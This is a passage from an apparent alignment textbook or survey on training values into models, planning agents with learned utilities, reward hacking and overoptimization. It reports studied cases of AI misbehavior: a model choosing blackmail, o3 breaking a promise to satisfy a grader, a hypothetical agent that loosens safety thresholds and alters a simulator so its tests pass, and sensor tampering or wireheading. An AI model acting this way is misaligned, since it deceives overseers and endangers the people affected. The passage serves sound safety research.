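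OpenAI is also relying more on models' understanding of values. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The Spec is a target that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully meet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that the company is exploring new training methods to help models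 internalize the principles.

One passage in the Spec limits how a model may act on its knowledge of people's values. If a model predicts that a user will regret sending an angry email, it may say so, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A policy of doing whatever the model predicts people would endorse on reflection would violate this rule, even if the predictions were excellent, because the user is meant to make the choice.

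Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If honesty, kindness and obedience all lead to the same reply, an example of that reply can't show which should take priority when they conflict. Kutasov and colleagues built their advice data around conflicts in which users could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, which may partly explain why so little of it was enough.

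### Knowing better and doing otherwise

The hardest case for these methods is a model that can state the right action, correctly predicts that people would approve of it, and does something else. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this case. Kutasov and colleagues had it write the advice data with a section of the constitution in its prompt, and training on those answers later cut its own misbehavior from 22% to about 1%. So Sonnet 4 could already make the right judgments when given the right text, and training mainly changed whether it acted on them without that text.

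The transcripts are less clear. In one, a model that chose blackmail wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail, called this an ethical gray area, and then put its assigned goal of serving American interests first. It never quite called the act wrong, so its choice may have reflected poor judgment as much as weak motivation. To separate the two, researchers could ask the same model in another conversation what the AI in the story should do and what people would think of it, then compare the answers with what the model did.

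The partly trained o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied fits the description better. In one run, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership objected to broken promises, but it still broke one to satisfy the grader.

These cases probably need different remedies. If a model knows what it should do but treats its situation as fiction, broader training should help. Kutasov and colleagues got a small but significant improvement just by adding descriptions of tools to harmlessness exercises, although the tools were never useful for the task. The new Model Spec addresses the same problem by telling models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation. If the model recognizes the situation but gives an assigned goal more weight than its values, it needs practice in weighing the two. If it does whatever the grader rewards, training on good explanations might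 only teach it which explanations graders reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards in environments that encourage it.

A developer could try to tell these cases apart by reminding the model, during a task, what the people affected would want. If its behavior improves, it probably had the knowledge but wasn't using it. If not, the developer could change the assigned goal, or the model's beliefs about the grader, and see which change affects its behavior. Reading the model's explanations is a weaker check and is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasons it writes may not be the ones it acts on.

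Kutasov and colleagues' models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers take it as a sign that the model had not fully identified with the character it was trained to be. If so, a model could know Claude's values thoroughly without holding them as its own.

All of these tests take place where failure does no harm. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes." Developers need an AI to refuse a catastrophic option when it has a real chance of succeeding, but they can't safely test for that directly. Carlsmith proposes getting reliable behavior in safe situations, making sure the AI isn't faking it, and studying how behavior carries over from one safe situation to another until developers can justifiably predict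 behavior in the dangerous ones. The step from advising users to resisting blackmail is a small example of behavior carrying over. Developers would need to know why it worked before relying on it for an AI with real power over the people who oversee it.

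## Planning agents that maximize a learned utility

With the methods described so far, developers try to train values into a policy and then have to test what it has learned. Engineers can instead build an explicit-objective agent, in which a world model predicts the outcome of each course of action, a learned utility scores the predicted outcomes, and a planner searches for the course of action with the highest expected score.

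### One decision, part by part

In pseudocode, a household robot of this kind works as follows:

```
repeat until the evening is over:
    observe the kitchen
    for each plan that the planner proposes:
        score[plan] = 0
        for each outcome that the world model predicts:
            score[plan] += probability of outcome * learned utility of outcome
    carry out the first action of the plan with the highest score
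```

Suppose it is ten at night, the sink is full, and a baby is asleep in the next room. The planner proposes three plans.

| Plan | Predicted outcomes (with utility) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Run the dishwasher now | 60%: clean dishes, baby sleeps on (10); 40%: clean dishes, baby wakes (−10) | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Wash the dishes by hand | 95%: clean dishes, no noise (9); 5%: a broken glass (−8) | 8.55 − 0.4 = 8.15 |
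| Leave them to soak | 100%: dirty dishes at breakfast, no noise (3) | 3 |

The robot washes the dishes by hand. An error in any of the three parts could have changed this choice. If the world model put the chance of waking the baby at 5%, the dishwasher would score 9 and be chosen. If the learned utility ignored noise, the dishwasher would score 10. And if the planner didn't include washing by hand among its options, the robot would leave the dishes to soak.

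### Scoring plans by what the agent will have learned

This robot already had a finished utility. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a rule for a planner that is still learning one. As in the earlier formula for utility under uncertainty, the agent weighs candidate utility functions by their probability, but the probabilities now come from a rule, supplied by the designers, that takes in everything the agent has done and observed:

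$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history, including the agent's predicted future actions and observations. $P(h\mid a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action $a$ now, and $P(u\mid h)$ is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function given $h$. The agent therefore scores each possible future using the beliefs about $u$ that it would hold at the end of that future, rather than its current beliefs.

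Suppose the robot can start dinner at six, when it gives a probability of 0.6 to the family wanting pasta and 0.4 to rice, or wait until half past six, when a parent will come home and say which. The right dinner is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and lateness subtracts 0.1. Starting the pasta now scores 0.6. If the robot scored waiting with its present probabilities, a future in which the parent asks for rice and gets it would score 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and one in which the parent asks for pasta and gets it would score 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The average, weighted by the same probabilities, is 0.42, so the robot would start the pasta. Dewey's rule scores each future with the probabilities the robot will have after hearing the parent's answer. Both futures then score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot waits.

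Dewey's rule also removes one reason for an agent to tamper with itself. Suppose the robot could overwrite its own memory to become certain that the family wanted nothing done. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that updates to the utility function in Dewey's scheme are an abstract process, not a physical one. When the robot considers this plan, it applies the designers' rule to the predicted history, and a history in which it edited its own memory contains no evidence that the family wants nothing done.

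Dewey leaves the hard part, choosing $P(u\mid h)$, to the designers. If a parent's words count as evidence, for example, the robot may gain by influencing what the parent says. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyzes learning processes that an agent can rig in this way.

### Scoring the world instead of the sensors

If the learned utility scores camera images, a cleaning robot can get a top score by taping a photograph of a clean kitchen over its lens. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. They argued that several kinds of agent would use it, including agents that maximize a reward they observe.

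Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first infer what is happening in the world and then score that:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $q$ is the agent's learned world model, $h$ is the record of the agent's actions and observations, $z$ is one possible history of the world's hidden states, and $P(z\mid h,q)$ is the probability of $z$ given $h$ under that model. Because $h$ includes actions, the model can take into account that the robot has taped a photograph of a clean kitchen over its lens, in which case the image is no evidence that the kitchen is clean.

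In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent in effect guesses the position of a switch that stays the same for four steps and then resets at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. It can watch the switch through a sensor or override the sensor with a reading of its choice. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, which averages 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it chooses to watch. If Hibbard had defined the utility by the sensor reading, the agent could have set the reading to match every guess and scored 1.

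Hibbard demonstrates this in two small examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The agent protects its sensor only because it needs fresh information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on continuing to observe. Everitt and Hutter add that an agent with no incentive to falsify its observations in this way may still gain by shifting the evidence about which utility function is right.

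Designers can't write $u_q$ in advance, because it refers to a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard has them write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent must match to something in its model, and the match can fail. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an agent that instead gets its scores by asking the simulated people in its world model to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1 and averaging their answers. Designers then don't need to list what people value, but the scores are only as good as the model's simulation of people.

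### When the world model changes

A capable agent keeps revising its world model, so matching a utility to the model once is not enough. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, which would leave the old utility undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model represents.

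In a system made of neural networks, the break can be harder to notice. Suppose the household robot's world model summarizes the kitchen in 500 numbers, and the learned utility relies on the seventeenth, which tracks dirt. After engineers retrain the world model, the seventeenth number might track moisture instead. The utility would still produce scores, but the robot would keep the dishes dry without cleaning them.

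De Blanc's remedy is a map $\phi$ that gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state $s'$ of the old one. The new utility is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

A computer searches for the pair of maps, $\phi$ and one in the opposite direction, that lets each model most accurately replace the other when predicting observations and the effects of actions.

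De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to stand at the right end, and then discovers there are five cells. In the best result from ten runs, the new right end corresponded to the old right end, so the agent kept its goal. The new middle cell corresponded about equally to the old second and third cells. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, its translated utility would be 1 for the new fourth cell and about 0.5 for the middle one. The calculation can't determine whether the agent's designers would agree with that translation.

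The method works only for small models with a finite number of states, and only if the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and presents it as a starting point. It may also be incomplete. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2024) argues that humans and other animals hold values partly in how they divide up the possibilities. On this view, if a robot's new model merged "grandmother's teapot" with "teapot", part of its values would be lost even if every score carried over.

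Hibbard's solution to false readings makes translation necessary. Designers could avoid translation by defining the utility on sensor readings, whose format stays the same as the agent's beliefs change, but then the robot could once again satisfy its utility by putting a photograph over the lens.

### Planning toward a forecast

A planner can also stray from the intended objective because it can't look far enough ahead. For example, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It chooses moves by simulating many continuations from the current position. The only reward is the result of the game, and most simulations stop long before the game ends, so AlphaZero uses a neural network to score the positions where they stop. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge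 in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that training adjusts this network to reduce the difference between its predictions and the actual results of games.

In general, a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead scores a plan by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H}\hat r(s_k)+\hat V(s_H)$$

where $s_k$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps, $\hat r$ is the reward there, and $\hat V$ is a value function that forecasts all the reward after step $H$. In chess every $\hat r$ is zero until the game ends, so $\hat V$ decides almost everything. If someone changed the rules tonight so that the checkmated player wins, AlphaZero would still steer toward positions that used to win, except where its search reached the end of the game. Its behavior would change fully only after more training, as with an ordinary policy.

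A value function is supposed to differ from the immediate reward, so the difference is a problem only when the value function's forecast is wrong. Suppose the household robot simulates only the next ten minutes. When its simulation of the dishwasher plan ends, the machine is running, the baby is still asleep, and the value function has to forecast the rest of the evening. If it learned from evenings before the baby was born, it will forecast 10, and the planner will choose the dishwasher over washing by hand, which scores 8.15. The world model could have predicted that the baby might wake, and the learned utility would have scored that correctly, but the simulation ends too early to include it.

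Experience corrects such forecasts gradually. If the baby wakes, the evening is worth −10, and a robot that moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward each result will lower it from 10 to 10 + 0.1 × (−10 − 10) = 8. That is just enough to make the robot wash by hand from then on. It then gets no more evidence about running the dishwasher at night, so its forecast stays at 8, although the true average is 2. If the tap breaks, the robot will run the dishwasher rather than leave the dishes to soak, even though soaking is worth more, at 3.

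### Byrnes's account of misaligned planners

*My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) bases a general account of AI risk on planners like this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities. Byrnes expects a system in which people write the reward function, while the world model, planner and value function keep learning as the agent works. The planner picks plans that the value function rates highly, so those ratings determine the agent's goals. Reward affects the goals only by changing the value function.

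The agent can then be misaligned in two ways. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (2026) defines "outer alignment" as a match between the reward and the designers' intentions, and "inner alignment" as a match between the value function's rating of each plan and the reward that plan would eventually bring. Hubinger and colleagues introduced these terms with learned optimizers in mind, whereas engineers built Byrnes's system to search for plans, so the agent certainly pursues goals, though which goals it pursues is uncertain.

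The reward function and value function also work from different inputs. Programmers can base reward on anything they can measure, such as a button press or correct answers to math problems. The value function can rate only concepts that the world model contains, so the agent can't plan to bring about something it has no concept of, however rewarding it would be. The agent can also have strong preferences about things that the reward function never scores, such as a plan to alter its own reward function.

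Byrnes gives several reasons to expect bad forecasts. One, which also applies to trained policies, is ambiguity. Penalties for lying fit "getting caught is bad" just as well as "lying is bad". The learning rule can also attribute an unexpected reward to the wrong cause. Byrnes compares this to a woman who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she was in love, and turned out to have the flu. Similarly, after the baby wakes, the robot could lower its rating of the dishwasher, ten o'clock, or the guest staying that night.

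Even a reward meant to produce balanced motives can produce competing ones, and an agent acting on one of them may eliminate the others. For example, someone who wants both candy and good health might throw out all the candy when they aren't hungry. De Blanc's problem also arises for the value function when the world model changes. Byrnes imagines an AI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, concludes that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

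How much this matters depends partly on what future AI looks like. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees with researchers who expect powerful AI to be more like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, than like language models. If they are wrong, the account still applies to any agent that ranks plans with a learned value function, but it covers fewer of the systems people worry about. Byrnes also argues from mechanisms and analogies to humans, which show how a forecast could go wrong but not how often or how badly.

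### Keeping a model of the caregiver's approval

An agent can also have a learned reward model without using it to plan. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built such an agent in *Value Internalization* to study how children keep their caregivers' values once the caregivers are gone. A simulated caregiver rewards the agent, which records the rewards and trains a network to predict them. After the caregiver leaves, the agent continues to learn, using the network's predictions as rewards. An ordinary policy still chooses its actions, so replacing the reward model would change the agent's behavior only gradually, as the policy learned from the new model's predictions.

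In the basic test, the agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reached a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An agent without an internal reward model then received only the penalty for moving, and soon stopped reaching the square. The agent with the internal model kept reaching it as often as one that still had a caregiver.

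The internal model also helped the agent adapt to new surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner reasoned that a reward model might carry over better than a policy because it only has to judge one action at a time, while a policy has to get a whole sequence right. They trained agents in grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and moved the agents to grids with five obstacles. By the caregiver's standard, agents that kept learning from the internal model did significantly better than agents with frozen policies. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of agents that still received the caregiver's rewards, although the results were averaged over ten runs, which may be too few to detect a modest difference.

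In another test, a second agent could reach its goal only if the first agent moved a boulder out of the way, and the caregiver rewarded the first agent when the second reached its goal. After the caregiver left, the agent with the internal model kept helping, while the one without it stopped.

The design failed when the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the inaccurate model scored highly. More supervision would probably have prevented this, since each doubling of the number of recorded rewards reduced the model's error about tenfold. But the caregiver in these grids rewarded one clearly visible event and never made a mistake, so the tests provide little evidence about values that are harder to recognize.

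A learner can mistake a means for the goal even when it has a perfect record of a caregiver's approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might more naturally reward the helper for moving the boulder than wait until the other agent arrives. A simple learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal. Byrnes sees a similar danger in value functions, which rate a means highly because of what follows it. An AI meant to do what its programmer wants could end up wanting to solve climate change for its own sake, because the programmer wanted it solved.

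*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous. People often approve of a situation because they expect good things to follow, so a reward model fitted to their approval can credit the means with some of the reward that belongs to the end. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 100 but is followed by 1,000 steps without reward, so the average is about 0.1 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives 5 for every step spent at the stage just before the goal, an agent that maximizes its average reward will stay at that stage forever, which in the kitchen example means keeping the sink full of hot, soapy water and never washing a plate.

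## What happens when a planner searches hard against a learned utility

An agent that stays at one stage forever because its learned reward overrates that stage is an extreme case of a general problem. A planner carries out the plan with the highest score, which a plan can get by being good or by being overrated. A learned utility can therefore be accurate about nearly every plan and badly wrong about the one the planner chooses.

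### Why the winning plan is overrated

Suppose a household robot compares equally good plans for the evening, and its learned utility scores each one with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the robot picks the highest-scoring plan, which is the one with the largest error. On average, the chosen plan is overrated by about 1.5 when the robot compares 10 plans, 2.5 when it compares 100, 3.2 when it compares 1,000, and 4.9 when it compares a million. About one error in a thousand exceeds 3.1, so a robot that scores a thousand plans will typically find one that large.

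This overrating does no harm as long as the plans are equally good. If true quality varies too, the planner selects partly for quality and partly for error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split when both are normal and independent. With both averages at zero, a plan that scores $s$ has an expected true quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

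If the two variances are equal, half of any score is error on average. The best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The score overstates the plan's value, but searching more still finds better plans.

Large errors can change this even when they are rare. Suppose the utility is exactly right about 9,999 plans in 10,000 and gives the remaining one a score of 20, regardless of its quality. The scores then correlate with true quality at 0.98. The table compares this utility with the one that makes normally distributed errors.

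| Plans compared | True quality of the winner, normal errors | True quality of the winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0 |

The second utility is better for a planner that compares a thousand plans, but it is useless for one that compares a million, because that planner will certainly find plans with the false score of 20. A utility's usefulness under heavy search depends on how common large errors are compared with equally large differences in real quality. Under the normal distribution, a plan truly worth 20 essentially never occurs, so a score of 20 is essentially always a mistake.

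Assuming that errors are independent can overstate or understate the risk. A million variations on washing the dishes share most of their errors, so they give the planner fewer chances to go wrong than a million unrelated plans would. But a planner that keeps adjusting its best plan to raise the score can reach errors that random sampling would almost never find.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For a planner, it means that a learned utility's accuracy on ordinary plans is a poor guide to its accuracy on plans selected for their high scores. In the mild form of the law, the chosen plan's true value is lower than its score. In the severe form, searching harder lowers the true value of the chosen plan, as in the last column of the table.

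### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy by one reward function could make it worse by another. They call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected return under the proxy, such as a learned reward, and $J_2$ is the expected return under the true reward.

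In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and is truly worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 but is truly worth 1.9.

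Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies doesn't change this. Unhackable pairs outside these two cases do exist when the set of policies is finite. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and serve better as training aids than as specifications to maximize. They recommend training a policy on such rewards in a safe setting, then validating it before deployment.

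Their definition is strict, as they acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it underrates some excellent policy that no search would reach, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more practical test, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy, such as typical human driving. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. The utility with rare large errors has a correlation of 0.98, but it would still be hackable by this test if the plans it overrates were even slightly worse than average.

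How much harm a planner can do depends on what the plans overrated by its learned utility do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective defined over outcomes. Its example is a hypothetical coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A random policy would be useless but safe, because getting such changes accepted takes skill.

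They prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires the objective to contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent might have to consider before finding one it can achieve. If any particular outcome is achievable in only one environment in a billion, the multiplier is a billion. The proof depends on assuming that the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the rest. Learned utilities are useful because values carry over from one case to another, so the theorem applies best to plans so unusual that nothing in the training data resembles them.

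### Measuring over-optimization

People had often seen this effect before 2022 but had seldom measured it. Gao and colleagues measured it by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the larger model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and recorded the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true reward.

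The true reward rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in true reward fitted

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected responses have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. If it peaked at 1,000 candidates, the formula would put the point where nothing is left at about 50 billion candidates, far beyond the tested range. Sampling at random is a weak form of search, which partly explains why best-of-N sampling works as well as it does.

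Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the amount of training data affects the true reward that can be reached by optimizing a proxy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and supplied the true reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any number of candidates. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons,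 which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. The plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well, but growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons fitted far worse.

Their theory treats selection as choosing among normally distributed qualities with the help of noisy comparisons, much like the robot's choice among plans. It gives an upper limit on the gain of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

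where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the permitted distance from the usual responses, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With $p$ near 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Beyond $K\approx\ln(pM)$, searching harder brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. The amount of search that a proxy can support therefore depends on how much people have taught it. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test this with human judgments, which may contain errors that a stand-in reward model doesn't make.

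*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N sampling leads to reward hacking when the number of candidates is large. It studies an alternative that chooses among the candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores.

### Turner's argument against maximizing evaluations

In 2022 Turner and Garrett Baker argued that developers should not build agents that search for the plan an evaluator rates highest. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* makes the case roughly as follows:

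1. The agent's aim is to find plans that get the highest possible rating.
2. Any evaluator that people can build greatly overrates some plans.
3. A real-world agent has so many plans available that some of the overrated ones are among them, and a capable agent will find them.
4. Improving the evaluator doesn't remove the problem, because the agent is searching for whatever errors remain.

The first premise applies only to an agent that seeks the highest rating any plan could receive. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but isn't searching in this way. Turner and Baker compare two children. One values working hard, and the other wants only to carry out plans that his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first. As the second child gets cleverer, he learns what sways his mother's judgment and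 eventually finds an argument so persuasive that she would approve of anything. He never has to tamper with her, because he is maximizing his own prediction of her verdict.

The second premise has exceptions. An evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan written out in full and 0 to everything else can't be exploited, but it is useless for finding plans that people couldn't have written themselves. The third premise rests on arithmetic, since ten options at each of twenty steps make $10^{20}$ plans.

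The fourth premise is the weakest. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and an evaluator needs to withstand only the errors that the agent can find. Turner and Baker reply that checking stops being easy when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to fool it. That is plausible for a very capable agent and a fixed evaluator, but they support it only with thought experiments. The measurements from language models show a gradual decline under random sampling.

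One commenter objected that human brains choose plans in roughly the way the essay condemns, and that nobody could feasibly build a generally capable AI that worked differently. Every planner does need some way to prefer one plan to another. Turner replied that people use evaluations to compare the few plans that occur to them, and don't search all possible plans for the one they would rate highest. Another commenter compared the brain to an image generator that combines a model of plausible pictures with a score for how well each fits the request, and that would produce noise if it maximized the score alone.

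However, considering only a few plans does not in itself protect against this problem. If the plans come from a network trained to produce highly rated ones, most of the search already happened during training. The objection therefore refutes a general rule against evaluators, but not the warning about how strongly a planner selects for high ratings.

### Three remedies and their costs

**Sampling from the better plans.** A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a person might carry out. It ranks the plans by utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution. Suppose the robot's utility has rare large errors, and each plan it overrates is actually worth −100. Choosing the top plan out of a million would yield −100. Choosing at random from the top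 1% gives a 1% chance of picking an overrated plan and an average result of about 1.6. Choosing from the top 0.1% raises that chance to 10% and lowers the average to about −7.

The right fraction depends on how common and how harmful the overrated plans are, which designers usually don't know. Designers also have to choose a base distribution. One made up of ordinary human behavior will contain few plans that go far beyond what people can do, while even the top 1% of random actions may be useless or dangerous. The protection also weakens with repetition. A robot that draws from the top 1% separately at each of three steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. One commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* described the method as a dial that trades capability for safety.

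**Penalizing uncertain scores.** Designers can train several utilities on the same judgments and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

$$\text{score}(a)=\text{mean}(a)-k\cdot\text{standard deviation}(a)$$

If five utilities give a plan 9, 9, 8, 2 and 1, the agent can count their disagreement against it. This approach, called pessimism, makes the agent reject some good plans because they are unfamiliar. It also fails when all the utilities make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data, and a hard search will favor plans they all overrate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes earlier findings that combining reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. The paper instead uses a single reward model and lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses during best-of-N sampling, reversing the bonus that exploration research gives agents for finding the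 unfamiliar.

**Staying near known behavior.** The drift penalty used in RLHF can also apply to a planner's choice of plans. Marklund and colleagues prove that optimizing an objective gently enough can improve on uninformed behavior, even if the objective contains very little information about what people want. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". But an agent held close to known behavior can't make full use of its abilities.

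The penalty also handles rare large errors less reliably than a quantilizer does. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each plan's original probability by $e^{\hat u/\beta}$. At a penalty strength of $\beta=1$, a false score of 20 multiplies a plan's probability by about 485 million. The robot would therefore almost always choose a plan it overrates, even though only one in 10,000 plans is overrated. Designers can limit the damage by capping the scores or strengthening the penalty, but both changes make real differences between good plans count for less.

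### The slower route through training

Training can push a policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, even though the policy doesn't search through plans for the highest score. An error affects the policy only after the policy produces a response that the reward model overrates. If one response in 10,000 gets a false score of 20, a policy that writes 1,000 responses per batch will produce one about every ten batches. Each time, training makes similar responses more likely, so the policy produces more of them and training reinforces them again. A planner that compares a million simulated plans would find about a hundred such errors before taking its first action.

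Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling did, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimize. In their setup, the drift penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the true reward reached at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on training settings. Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the formula fitted to reinforcement learning also described policies trained directly on preferences, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

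The slower pace gives developers time to read the policy's responses, collect new judgments on them and correct the reward model. With a planner, they may get no such chance, because it can find an overrated plan in its world model and do serious harm the first time it acts on it. But a policy that is trained slowly can still fail suddenly. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Developers who watched only the reward model's score would have missed the collapse.

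## Whether explicit-objective agents are safer than trained policies

A planner can find a plan that its utility function overrates before anyone corrects the function. Some safety researchers still prefer explicit objectives, because engineers at least know where the objective is. They argue that engineers can read the objective, edit it, and predict behavior from it, and that the goal cannot diverge from the training signal. These claims are all plausible for a small agent with a hand-written utility function, but they need further assumptions when the utility function, world model and planner are large trained networks.

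### Four advantages and what they depend on

Engineers can read a rule such as "+1 for each clean plate". They can't read a utility network with a billion parameters, but they can query it. If they check how it scores a kitchen fire, they learn something about what the planner will maximize, whereas a policy's response to a simulated fire is an action that might fit several goals. However, the utility network takes its input from the world model, and if that model summarizes the kitchen in 500 numbers, engineers have to know which numbers represent a fire before they can check its score.

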